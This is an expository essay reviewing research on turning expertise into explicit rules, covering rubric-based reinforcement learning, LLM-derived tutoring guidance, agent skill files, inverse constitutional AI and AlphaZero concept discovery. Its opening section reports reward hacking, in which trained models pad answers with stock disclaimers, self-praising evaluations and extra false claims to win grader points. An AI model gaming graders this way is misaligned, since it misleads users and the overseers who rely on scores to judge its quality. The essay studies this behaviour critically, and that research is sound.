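Developers also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a common formula for the score. It is the fraction of the rubric's total points, ignoring minus signs, that an answer earns by meeting positive criteria and avoiding negative ones.

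Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child's nosebleed, and two answers come back.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to lean forward and pinch the nose | 8 | Met | Met |
| Explains when to get urgent help | 5 | Met | Met |
| Suggests ways to prevent nosebleeds | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends tilting the head back | −4 | Avoided | Avoided |

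The short answer scores (8 + 5 + 4) / 20 = 0.85, and the long one scores 20 / 20 = 1. If the long answer also recommends aspirin, which makes bleeding worse, it still scores 1 because no criterion mentions aspirin. Training then makes answers like it more likely, even though a physician reading both would pick the short one.

Reward hacking is when a model gains points in ways that don't make its answers better. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for reward hacking caused by graders that misapply a rubric and by rubrics that leave something out. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader or a strong one. A reference panel of three more capable models marked the same answers but played no part in the training.

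With the weak grader, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Among medical criteria that the weak grader newly marked as met, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent. With the strong grader, that share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated or merely touched on the right topic.

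A better grader can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader against answers from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

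This may be because about 90 per cent of the rubrics' points were for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting, and less than 9 per cent were for being correct or for leaving something out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that an answer can meet by adding a stock line about consulting a healthcare provider. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Much like a student who asks every question on the list, the trained model gave longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

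HealthBench is less lopsided, with about 76 per cent of its points for including things, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern there. This complicates their use of the strong-grader model's rising HealthBench score as evidence that it was improving. When the panel judged without a rubric, it liked this same medical model's answers less than the original model's.

The overall preference came from a panel of language models rather than physicians. The models agreed with human graders on individual criteria roughly as well as humans agree with one another, but that doesn't show that they judge whole answers as experts do. They might mark down long answers more than a physician would. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model in each condition and didn't test whether changing the balance of the rubrics would solve the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also uses a stronger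 model to check the training grader, warns that the stronger model isn't ground truth.

Other researchers have seen parts of the same pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 study by He and colleagues, in which models learned to fool the grader by adding wordy evaluations of their own answers. He and colleagues then added criteria against this. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) split rubrics into aspects of quality and found that some aspects got steadily worse as the total score rose. Models favoured the aspects with the most criteria.

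Xia and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to compare answers separately on each aspect, so that an aspect with many criteria can't outweigh the others. The other is to use overall preferences between answers to find aspects that the rubric has missed. Xia and colleagues report better answers in tests on chat, science and medicine. The second remedy resembles ripple-down rules, in which an expert's verdict on a whole case reveals what the written rules lack, but it is limited by the quality of the preferences it uses.

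## Rules that language models write from expert behaviour and from their own practice

Policy capturing requires someone to describe each case by a few numerical cues, but a language model can read cases as ordinary text and write its rules in ordinary language. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had a model read experts' replies to children's mistakes in maths tutoring and write guidance from them. This guidance worked better than guidance from interviews with experts, though the experiments support only part of the title's claim.

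### A framework from interviews with teachers

The interview-based guidance came from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, who used cognitive task analysis with four experienced maths teachers. Their material was transcripts of lessons in which novice tutors taught American primary school children by text chat. Two of the teachers rewrote the tutors' replies to mistakes. At weekly meetings they discussed what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. Their answers became three steps, each with a menu of options:

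1. Infer the type of error, such as a guess, a careless slip or a misread question.
2. Choose a strategy, such as giving a hint, asking a question or simplifying the problem.
3. Identify the intention behind the strategy, such as diagnosing the mistake or motivating the student.

The other two teachers then confirmed that they could use the steps in their own replies.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 reply to mistakes with and without this framework. Without knowing where each reply came from, teachers compared it with the novice tutor's original on a scale from −2 (the original is much better) to 2 (the new reply is much better).

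| Who wrote the reply | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Expert teachers | 1.02 |
| GPT-4, choosing its own options from the framework | 0.84 |
| GPT-4, given an expert's options for that conversation | 0.83 |
| GPT-4, without the framework | 0.51 |
| GPT-4, given random options | 0.26 |

In one conversation, a child said that 15 minus 6 was 11. GPT-4 without the framework congratulated the child. When an expert chose the framework's options, GPT-4 split 15 into 10 and 5 and showed how to take the 6 from the 10. Random options made its replies worse than using no framework, so the options have to fit the mistake, but the framework has no rules for matching options to mistakes. GPT-4 did as well when it chose the options itself as when experts chose them, which suggests that it could already choose sensibly once prompted.

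### Guidance from 320 tutoring exchanges

Cho and colleagues gave 320 exchanges from the same collection to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Each exchange ended with a child's mistake, the novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply. They asked GPT-4o to extract the thinking that experts do before they reply and to set it out as steps. It produced eight:

1. Identify the mistake.
2. Acknowledge the student's effort.
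3. Clarify the concept.
4. Ask probing questions.
5. Give a corrective example.
6. Encourage another attempt.
7. Check for understanding.
8. End with praise.

GPT-4o also wrote a version limited to three steps, to match the teachers' framework, and a version from general knowledge without reading any exchanges.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations. It then scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. In the second, people with no experience of maths tutoring each read one kind of guidance and three worked examples, then replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored these replies for usefulness and caring, and Cho and colleagues measured how far each reply fell short of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

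| Guidance | Scores of GPT-4o's replies, compared with no guidance | Number of novices | Novices' gap to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99 | 0.84 |
| Teachers' framework | +0.47 | 87 | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o without exchanges | +0.43 | 85 | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-4o from exchanges, three steps | +0.62 | 94 | 0.46 |
| Written by GPT-4o from exchanges, any number of steps | +0.72 | 91 | −0.09 |

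GPT-4o's replies scored 0.246 points higher with the eight steps than with the teachers' framework, and the eight steps narrowed the novices' gap by a further 0.517 points. Forcing GPT-4o to use three steps lowered its replies' scores by 0.093 points and widened the novices' gap by 0.552 points.

The novices' scores varied a great deal, and in a regression the kind of guidance and the participants' characteristics together explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in the gap. The average gap for novices who read the eight steps could plausibly be anywhere from −0.78 to 0.61, so the study doesn't show that they had caught up with the experts. In the same regression, the teachers' framework had no statistically significant advantage over no guidance, so it may not have helped novices at all.

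### Whether GPT-4o explained the experts

Most of the advantage over the teachers' framework came from higher scores for caring. In GPT-4o's own replies, the eight steps raised the score for caring by 0.448 points and the score for sounding human by 0.119. The score for usefulness rose by 0.170, which could have been chance. Among the novices, the gap in caring was 0.818 points smaller with the eight steps than with the framework. The gap in usefulness did not differ significantly.

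Two of the eight steps call for encouragement, one at the start of the reply and one at the end of the conversation. Encouragement is only one of about ten strategies in the framework. A novice who opens every reply with "Good try" will probably score higher for caring, much as a model can gain points on a medical rubric by adding a stock line about seeing a doctor.

Praise doesn't seem to separate experts from novices. Cho and colleagues print an exchange in which a child says that someone who had 4 cookies and ate 3 has 10 left. The novice tutor praises the attempt and awards a point, but gives no help. The expert also praises the attempt, then suggests drawing four cookies and erasing three. Wang and colleagues had found that phrases appreciating the child's effort were typical of GPT-4's replies without the framework. Teachers rated those replies well below the experts'.

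General advice can also produce caring replies. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o two sets of tips on correcting students, published by American colleges for teachers or tutors of any subject. Neither set differed significantly from the eight steps in overall score. The eight steps did better on usefulness, by 0.404 and 0.603 points, but one set of tips did better on caring. When GPT-4o could search all 420 available exchanges instead of reading 320, its guidance scored higher overall than both sets of tips, again because of usefulness. Reading the exchanges therefore seems to have helped GPT-4o write advice suited to maths. But the clearest advantage of its advice over the teachers' framework was in caring, and general tips produced replies that were just as caring.

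The experts' own scores also cast doubt on the title's claim. Their replies scored 0.675 points lower than GPT-4o's replies with the eight steps and only about 0.04 points higher than its replies with no guidance. Someone who follows an accurate description of what experts do should score about as well as the experts, not much better. Either GPT-4o's guidance improved on the experts' practice, and so doesn't simply describe it, or the scoring undervalued the experts.

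The scoring may have put the teachers at a disadvantage. Cho and colleagues redefined usefulness to favour replies that lead students to correct themselves over replies that give the answer. The teachers had written their replies for the earlier study, which had no such rule. In the conversation about 15 minus 6, the expert gave the answer away by counting down from 14 to 9. When Wang and colleagues had teachers rate replies without knowing their source, the teachers rated the experts' replies above every model's, although those models were older than GPT-4o.

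GPT-4o wrote the guidance and the replies, and also scored the replies. To check for bias towards its own work, Cho and colleagues had another company's model, Grok 4 Fast, rescore the replies, and the main results held. They then repeated the whole first experiment with Anthropic's Claude models. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, guidance written from the exchanges again beat the teachers' framework. But it was not significantly better than guidance the same models had written without reading any exchanges, possibly because these newer models relied mostly on what they had already learned about tutoring. With the weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the teachers' framework did better than any guidance the model wrote from the exchanges.

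Eight people with tutoring experience, four undergraduates and four doctoral students, also rated a sample of 40 replies without knowing who or what had produced them. Six people rated each reply. The rank correlation between their average ratings and GPT-4o's was .71 overall, .79 for caring, .54 for usefulness and .53 for sounding human. GPT-4o's ratings matched the tutors' less closely on usefulness than on caring, even though the tutors agreed well with one another about usefulness. These results give some support to GPT-4o's scoring, but they don't test the main result, because the 40 replies came from seven sources, too few from each to show whether tutors prefer replies based on the eight steps to replies based on the framework.

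The comparison with human experts also relies on this one framework, which Wang and colleagues designed as a set of decisions to make before replying. Cho and colleagues supplied it as a bare list of options, but each of GPT-4o's steps came with a sentence or two of explanation. When GPT-4o was limited to three steps, its guidance was no longer significantly better than the framework in either experiment. The teachers might have done better if asked to write a page of advice for beginners.

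Cho and colleagues interpret their results as support for Polanyi's view that experts know more than they can tell. The framework's main omission was an instruction to encourage the child every time, which any of the four teachers could probably have put into words. In Collins's terms, that would make it relational tacit knowledge.

They also argue that GPT-4o learned how experts decide rather than copying their style. When it wrote guidance from one to three exchanges, the replies scored near or below the experts' level, and the scores were unstable. With many more exchanges, the replies scored consistently higher than the experts'. But a style may also take more than three examples to pick up. A more direct test would have people follow the guidance in new conversations and check whether they choose the same strategies as the experts. Wang and colleagues recorded the experts' choices for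 each conversation, so the data for this test already exist.

The experiments are better evidence of transfer. Novices who spent a few minutes reading the eight steps wrote higher-scoring replies than novices who read the teachers' framework. Neither study measured whether children learned more.

### Instruction files for AI agents

GPT-4o was describing other people's competence, but a model might also describe its own, so that it or another model could use the description later. Developers already give written instructions to agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands and edit files. The instructions often come in a folder, called a skill, that may also contain scripts and worked examples.

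In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such files help on 87 tasks, such as comparing investment funds' regulatory filings and scheduling work in a factory. People who knew the field wrote or selected the files, which had to contain expertise about a type of problem and not the answer to the task. Eighteen combinations of model and software attempted each task three times with the files and three times without, and automatic tests marked the results. The average pass rate was 33.9 per cent without the files and 50.5 per cent with them.

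The gains were largest where the files contained specialist knowledge that the models didn't use unprompted. In one task, agents had to use records of river flow to identify places at risk of flooding. Without the file, they improvised methods and passed 1.9 per cent of the time. The file named the statistical distribution that American government hydrologists use and explained how to fit it, and the pass rate rose to 68.5 per cent.

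These averages probably overstate the effect of most instruction files. Li and colleagues chose files from the top quarter by quality and rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that performance on the same benchmark dropped substantially when agents had to choose which files to load, and when irrelevant files were mixed in with the useful ones.

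The longest and most comprehensive files raised the pass rate by only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for compact files and 21.5 for files of standard length, although only five tasks had files that long. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the files lowered the pass rate. In some of these cases, a file prescribed an elaborate method without explaining when a simpler one would do, and agents that followed it struggled. GARVAN-ES1's engineers had a similar problem with rules that were correct only in the context the expert had in mind.

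### Files that models write for themselves

Li and colleagues also had three of the systems write their own files. An agent read the task and wrote instructions for it, and then a fresh session of the same model attempted the task with only those instructions. All three systems did worse than with no file.

| System | No file | File the model wrote | File from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
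| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

To find out why, Li and colleagues read a few runs with unusually large differences. In 10 of the 12 runs they examined from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the file. In a Claude Code run, writing the instructions used up the time for the task. When agents did use their files, they sometimes followed mistakes in them. One file specified millimetres as the unit for a scanned object's measurements, and the agent calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Li and colleagues later changed that task's test to accept millimetres as well. The file behind the clearest success was hardly a reusable skill, since it listed the exact faults in the program that the agent had to repair.

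Unused files explain why the pass rate didn't rise, but not why it fell by 11 points. Missing runs could account for at most about 3 of those points, so the audit may explain only part of the drop. The size of the drop is also uncertain. In *SoK* (2026), which covers seven systems on an earlier version of the benchmark, files that models wrote for themselves lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 points on average.

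Li and colleagues told the agent not to solve the task while writing, so it had to give instructions for work it hadn't yet done. Their result therefore doesn't show that models have skills they can't describe. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that these files are also made for one task and used immediately, rather than distilling lessons for tasks the writer hasn't seen. A person's file can contain facts the model lacks, but a file the model writes before trying the task mostly contains what it already knows. Giving a strong model's file to a weaker model would better test whether the strong model can put its skill into words.

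Revising a model's first draft can produce a much better file. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that starts from a generic file and improves it automatically. On SkillsBench tasks, an agent passed 60.7 per cent of the time with the improved files, 56.4 per cent with files written by people and 45.5 per cent with no file. Files that the model wrote for itself without this revision again did slightly worse than no file, at 42.9 per cent. Similarly, with ripple-down rules, experts wrote better rules by correcting particular mistakes than by stating everything in advance. But repeated revision may keep whatever happens to raise the score, so a file's success doesn't show that it accurately describes how the model does the task.

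### Recovering principles from preferences

Cho and colleagues judged GPT-4o's guidance by the quality of the replies it produced. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead tests how accurately written principles reproduce preference labels, which record whether a person or a model preferred one answer or another. Developers use these labels to train and rank language models, but a set of thousands of labels doesn't include an explanation of what the labellers wanted.

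In constitutional AI, a model judges answers by a written list of principles called a constitution. Findeis and colleagues go in the opposite direction and look for the constitution that best accounts for a set of judgements. In symbols, they look for the constitution c that achieves

max agreement(pₒ, p_M(c)), with |c| ≤ n

where pₒ is the original set of preferences, p_M(c) is the set of preferences that a model M expresses when it follows c, and n is the largest number of principles allowed. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets match.

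Their method has five steps:

1. A language model looks at one pair of answers at a time, with the label, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the labelled pairs. For each pair, it reports which answer the principle favours or that the principle isn't relevant.
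5. The program discards principles that don't help or that are relevant to less than a tenth of the pairs. It ranks the others by the number of labels they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top few.

An invented example with 100 labelled pairs shows how the filter works.

| Principle | Right | Wrong | Not relevant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the more detailed answer | 48 | 22 | 30 | Ranked first, with a score of 26 |
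| Prefer the answer that admits uncertainty | 12 | 3 | 85 | Ranked second, with a score of 9 |
| Prefer the answer that refuses a dangerous request | 6 | 0 | 94 | Discarded as too rarely relevant |

The last principle is never wrong, and the labellers may care about it most. The filter removes it because a principle that fits only a few pairs may fit them by luck. The constitution can therefore agree with most of the labels and still lack rules for rare but important cases, just as a model of a judge can lack a weight for a broken leg.

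Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs that four people had labelled. GPT-4o wrote constitutions from 65 of the pairs and then used them to predict the labels of 65 others. It did about as well as it had without a constitution. This is weak evidence about the constitutions, because GPT-4o's default choices already matched most of the labellers' preferences, and it could have made the same choices without using the principles.

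Reversing every label made the test harder, because GPT-4o then had to follow principles that went against its own preferences. Without a constitution, it agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed labels. With a constitution written from other reversed labels, it agreed with 66 per cent, where guessing would give 50. In a larger test, with 324 pairs for writing the constitution and 324 for checking it, agreement rose from 34 per cent without a constitution to 61 per cent with one.

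The constitutions evidently captured something but lost a good deal. GPT-4o's unstated preferences, when reversed, predicted the labels better than the principles it wrote to explain them. If GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed labels, choosing the opposite answer every time would have matched 73 per cent. A single instruction to pick the answer it liked less could therefore have beaten the written principles by 7 points in the small test and, by the same arithmetic, 5 points in the large one.

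How much a constitution recovers also depends on which model uses it. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance on the reversed labels, even with constitutions that GPT-4o could use. Claude models did better than GPT-3.5 with one of these constitutions but still lost some accuracy. Ryle's chess player likewise struggled to apply maxims that a better player could have used.

Findeis and colleagues call a constitution a "lossy" and non-unique compression of the labels, because it leaves information out and other principles might fit the labels equally well. A constitution that agrees with the labels therefore doesn't prove that the labellers had its principles in mind. The model that proposes the principles also justifies choices one at a time after seeing the result, as Compton and Jansen thought experts do when an engineer asks for their reasons.

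The researchers could compare the principles with the true ones only when they had made up the preferences themselves. In one such set, the labels favoured cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon ice cream over raspberry. Given 30 pairs for each set, the method often produced principles that closely matched the originals. The originals were simple rules written before the labels existed, so recovering them was much easier than putting an expert's judgement into words.

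## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, outputs only moves and numbers, so it can't describe its own skill when asked, as a language model can. Researchers instead looked for its knowledge in its activations, then showed four of the world's best players positions that seemed to depend on that knowledge. Afterwards, the players chose AlphaZero's moves more often, but it is less clear what they had learned.

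### How AlphaZero learned chess

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position, gives each possible move a probability, and predicts the result of the game as a number between −1 and 1. The search tries out sequences of moves, uses the network to rate the positions they lead to, and spends more time on the sequences that look best.

AlphaZero never sees a human game. Its network begins with random weights, so its first games are nonsense. As the program plays against itself, training adjusts the weights to bring the network's immediate move probabilities closer to those the search arrived at, and its predicted results closer to the actual ones. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training examples. A long calculation turns into a quick judgement, as in Anderson's account of knowledge compilation, but AlphaZero never had verbal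 instructions to start from.

### Human concepts in the network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether AlphaZero's network contained ideas that chess players would recognise. They used concepts that a computer can calculate for any position, such as whether a player still has both bishops, how freely the pieces can move and how safe the king is. Many came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose developers had written human knowledge into its formula for rating positions.

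For each concept, McGrath and colleagues trained a probe, which is a simple formula for predicting the concept from the activations in one layer of the network. The probe is a weighted sum like the one in policy capturing, but its cues are thousands of activations. For yes-or-no concepts, it converts the sum into a probability. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They also trained probes on the bare board position and on an untrained network, because if a concept is easy to predict from those, predicting it from AlphaZero's activations is not evidence that AlphaZero learned it.

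Probes on the trained network predicted many human concepts well, though not perfectly. When the researchers repeated the test on versions saved during a million steps of training, accuracy often stayed low until about step 32,000 and then rose sharply. They also worked out how much each concept contributed to the network's rating of a position. Material, the total value of a player's pieces, mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later. After 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those beginners learn.

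Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between versions of AlphaZero before he had seen the other results. He thought the version from step 16,000 had only a crude understanding of material, the version from step 32,000 had a solid one, and the main improvement after that was in judging attacks on the king. His assessment fits the order in the regression results, which makes that order less likely to be an artefact of the method.

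A probe can show that a layer contains information about king safety, but not that the network uses that information to choose moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) comes closer to testing this in another chess network. It measures how the moves that each layer favours would change the same Stockfish concepts.

The probes also left much of AlphaZero unexplained. Their accuracy usually stopped rising about halfway through the network, so the later layers were either selecting moves or computing something outside the list of human concepts. As AlphaZero became stronger, its activations matched Stockfish's measure of threats more closely at first, then less closely.

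### Finding concepts that have no name

Researchers can't train a probe for an unnamed concept, because they have no known values for it to predict. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* by comparing lines of play that AlphaZero's search rated higher with lines it rated lower.

The researchers started with two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 rating points apart, which means the stronger one would score about 61 per cent on average against the other. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions chose different moves, since these were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training. For each position, they paired the line AlphaZero's search chose with one or more inferior lines, leaving out pairs that the search had rated about equally.

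They then looked for a direction in the activations. A direction is a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer, which gives any position a score by adding up the weighted activations. The direction v had to satisfy

v · zₜ⁺ > v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

where zₜ⁺ holds the activations after t moves of the preferred line and zₜ⁻ those after t moves of an inferior line. For plans whose purpose is to prevent something, the inequality runs the other way. Among the directions that meet the condition, the method picks one whose weights have the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs, which leaves most of them at zero.

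Here is an invented example with three activations:

| | Preferred line | Inferior line |
|---|---|---|
| After one move | 2, 5, 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| After two moves | 2, 6, 3 | 2, 4, 2 |

The first activation is the same in both lines. The third is lower in the preferred line after one move but higher after two. Only the second is higher in the preferred line both times, so the method would give it all the weight. A real layer can have 16,384 activations, and the real comparisons used longer lines that branched off at several points.

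Schut and colleagues call each such direction a concept. Its examples are positions where the same direction separates the preferred line from an inferior one. (Researchers have also planted concept directions in language models' activations, to see whether the models can report them.)

### Choosing concepts worth teaching

Many of these directions applied to only one position or matched concepts that people already knew. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could help another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than a fifth of the concept's examples. They trained it to copy the teacher's move probabilities on some examples and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

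This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The student learned the rest efficiently. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

The researchers then filtered the concepts for novelty. They recorded the network's activations for positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and broke each set of activations down into its basic patterns. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns could reconstruct its direction more accurately than the same number of human patterns could, whatever that number was. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 per cent of concepts passed both filters.

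A concept can pass the novelty filter even if people already know it. The filter relies on recorded games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely appears in them because good opponents prevent it. The filter also compares the games as AlphaZero's network represents them, and that representation may leave out distinctions that matter to people.

### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept in every phase:

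1. The player solved the puzzles without help.
2. The player studied the same puzzles together with the lines AlphaZero had calculated.
3. The player solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random. They never told the players which puzzles belonged together or described any concept to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

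| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |

The players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, assuming player 4's last score was 7 out of 16. The published table gives that score as 7 out of 15, but the 6-point gain printed beside it fits 7 out of 16. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

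### A queen sacrifice

In one puzzle from the first phase, the grandmaster moved a white bishop to e3, a natural move that brings a piece into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead. Its calculation continued as follows:

| Moves | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9.Bg5 h6 | The bishop goes to g5, and Black attacks it with a pawn. |
| 10.Be3 O-O | The bishop retreats to e3, where the grandmaster wanted it. Black castles. |
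| 11.Nxd4 exd4 | White's knight captures on d4, and a black pawn recaptures. |
| 12.Qxd4 Ng4 | White's queen takes the pawn. Black moves a knight out of the way, so a black bishop now attacks the queen. |
| 13.hxg4 Bxd4 | White takes the knight and lets the bishop take the queen. |
| 14.Bxd4 | White's bishop recaptures. |

White has given up a queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six. White then goes on developing the other pieces rather than winning the material back at once. The bishop's detour to g5 has lured Black's pawn to h6, though it looks like a waste of time because the bishop ends up on e3 anyway. White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn weren't there.

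In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to push a pawn from in front of White's king. The grandmaster missed both ideas at first, and solved none of the concept's four puzzles in the first phase but two of four new ones in the third.

### What the players could put into words

The players wrote down their thoughts during the study. They called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new", and one called a position "not easy to understand". They could also explain particular moves after seeing the solution. One wrote that the quiet queen move stops a black knight from reaching a good square, protects a weak point and puts the queen on a better square for the later pawn push, which the player called "not natural".

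This explains a good move in one position, but not what that puzzle has in common with the queen sacrifice. Schut and colleagues themselves suggested that the concept uses the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and defensive aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. Much good chess fits that description, so a player could hardly use it to recognise new cases. They admit that their explanations may not capture the concepts fully and that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles share.

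They also linked the concept's direction to the directions for known concepts, namely gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links make sense for these puzzles but are still far from a rule.

If the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts, they learned them from examples alone, much as an apprentice learns by watching a master, and neither they nor the network could put the concepts into words. Biederman and Shiffrar's novices, by contrast, learned about the chick's bead from a stated rule.

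### Whether the players learned the concepts

Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and accept that four people are too few for firm conclusions. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. If scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, an average gain of 0.85 requires a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain could still be statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure implies.

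A bigger problem is that the paper describes no control group. The puzzles were assigned at random, so the later ones were probably not much easier overall, but we can't tell what the players gained from the second phase. They had just seen that the natural move was often wrong, so a player who learned only to distrust the first idea and look for something strange might also have done better. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think top players are less susceptible because they routinely look for moves that aren't obvious. The first player's rise from zero to five could have come from this kind of distrust or from learning AlphaZero's concepts.

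The experiments with networks did include the missing comparison. Students trained on a concept's examples improved more on that concept than students trained on random positions, which suggests that the examples taught something specific. But the concept-trained students also improved more when tested on random positions, so at least part of the benefit was general. The concept examples may simply have been better for learning how AlphaZero plays.

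Because the grandmasters studied different concepts, the researchers could have made a similar comparison by also testing each player on another player's puzzles. If scores had risen just as much on concepts the player hadn't studied, the gain would have come from practice with AlphaZero's style. The researchers could also have given some players equally hard positions that had no concept in common.

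The scores measured how often players predicted AlphaZero's moves, and the study didn't test whether the players won more games. AlphaZero is much stronger than any human, so its moves are generally good ones to learn, but a person may not be able to handle the positions they lead to, such as having to play on without a queen after copying the queen sacrifice.

Strong players can apparently learn from a program's moves even when nobody has sorted the moves by concept. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players had improved since programs surpassed them. It attributes this to players breaking away from traditional strategies. But that explanation also makes it more plausible that the grandmasters improved because they loosened old habits in general.

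### From examples back to words

Later researchers have questioned how general such concepts are. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess. It looks for human concepts in a different network, which plays at grandmaster level in standard chess but closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. A network's apparent grasp of a concept may therefore depend partly on familiar arrangements of pieces. Testing AlphaZero's concepts in Chess960 would show whether they share this limitation.

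Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, try to supply the missing verbal explanations. They had language models explain chess moves and scored each explanation by how well the motif it described held up in new positions. When simply asked for an explanation, leading models did poorly, often relying on superficial features of the board.

Their method, BinProp, looks for properties that appear in one continuation but not in the other. One example, from a 2019 game between Magnus Carlsen and Viswanathan Anand, compares the pawn move Anand played with the one Stockfish rated higher. Like Schut and colleagues' method, BinProp learns by contrasting two lines, but it produces a description in words instead of a direction in the activations. It improved the score of every language model tested and nearly tripled the average score. It also found useful concepts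 in Go, draughts and shogi without further adjustment.

The score is computed automatically, so it doesn't measure whether a player who reads the explanations chooses better moves. It also doesn't measure whether the explanations are faithful to the chess engine's calculations, because a motif can distinguish good continuations from bad ones in hundreds of positions even if nothing in those calculations corresponds to it.

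## Language models reporting preferences they learned in training

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can readily describe its preferences, so the difficulty is checking whether the description is accurate. Morris and colleagues found that people choosing homes describe quite well how much weight they give each attribute, but the researchers had to estimate those weights from each person's choices. With a language model, researchers can choose the weights themselves, train the model to use them, and then prompt it to report them.

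### Giving a model random preferences

Plunkett, Morris, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability* with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They made up 100 decision-makers and gave each one a different type of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between two flats, and Thor between two refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100.

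This invented example describes flats by only three attributes, each scaled from 0 (the lowest possible figure) to 1 (the highest).

| Attribute | Macbeth's weight | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −60 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Ceiling height | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Natural light | 90 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | −32 | 46 |

Macbeth takes flat B, partly because it is smaller. The training example describes the two flats and gives the answer "B", but it never mentions the weights.

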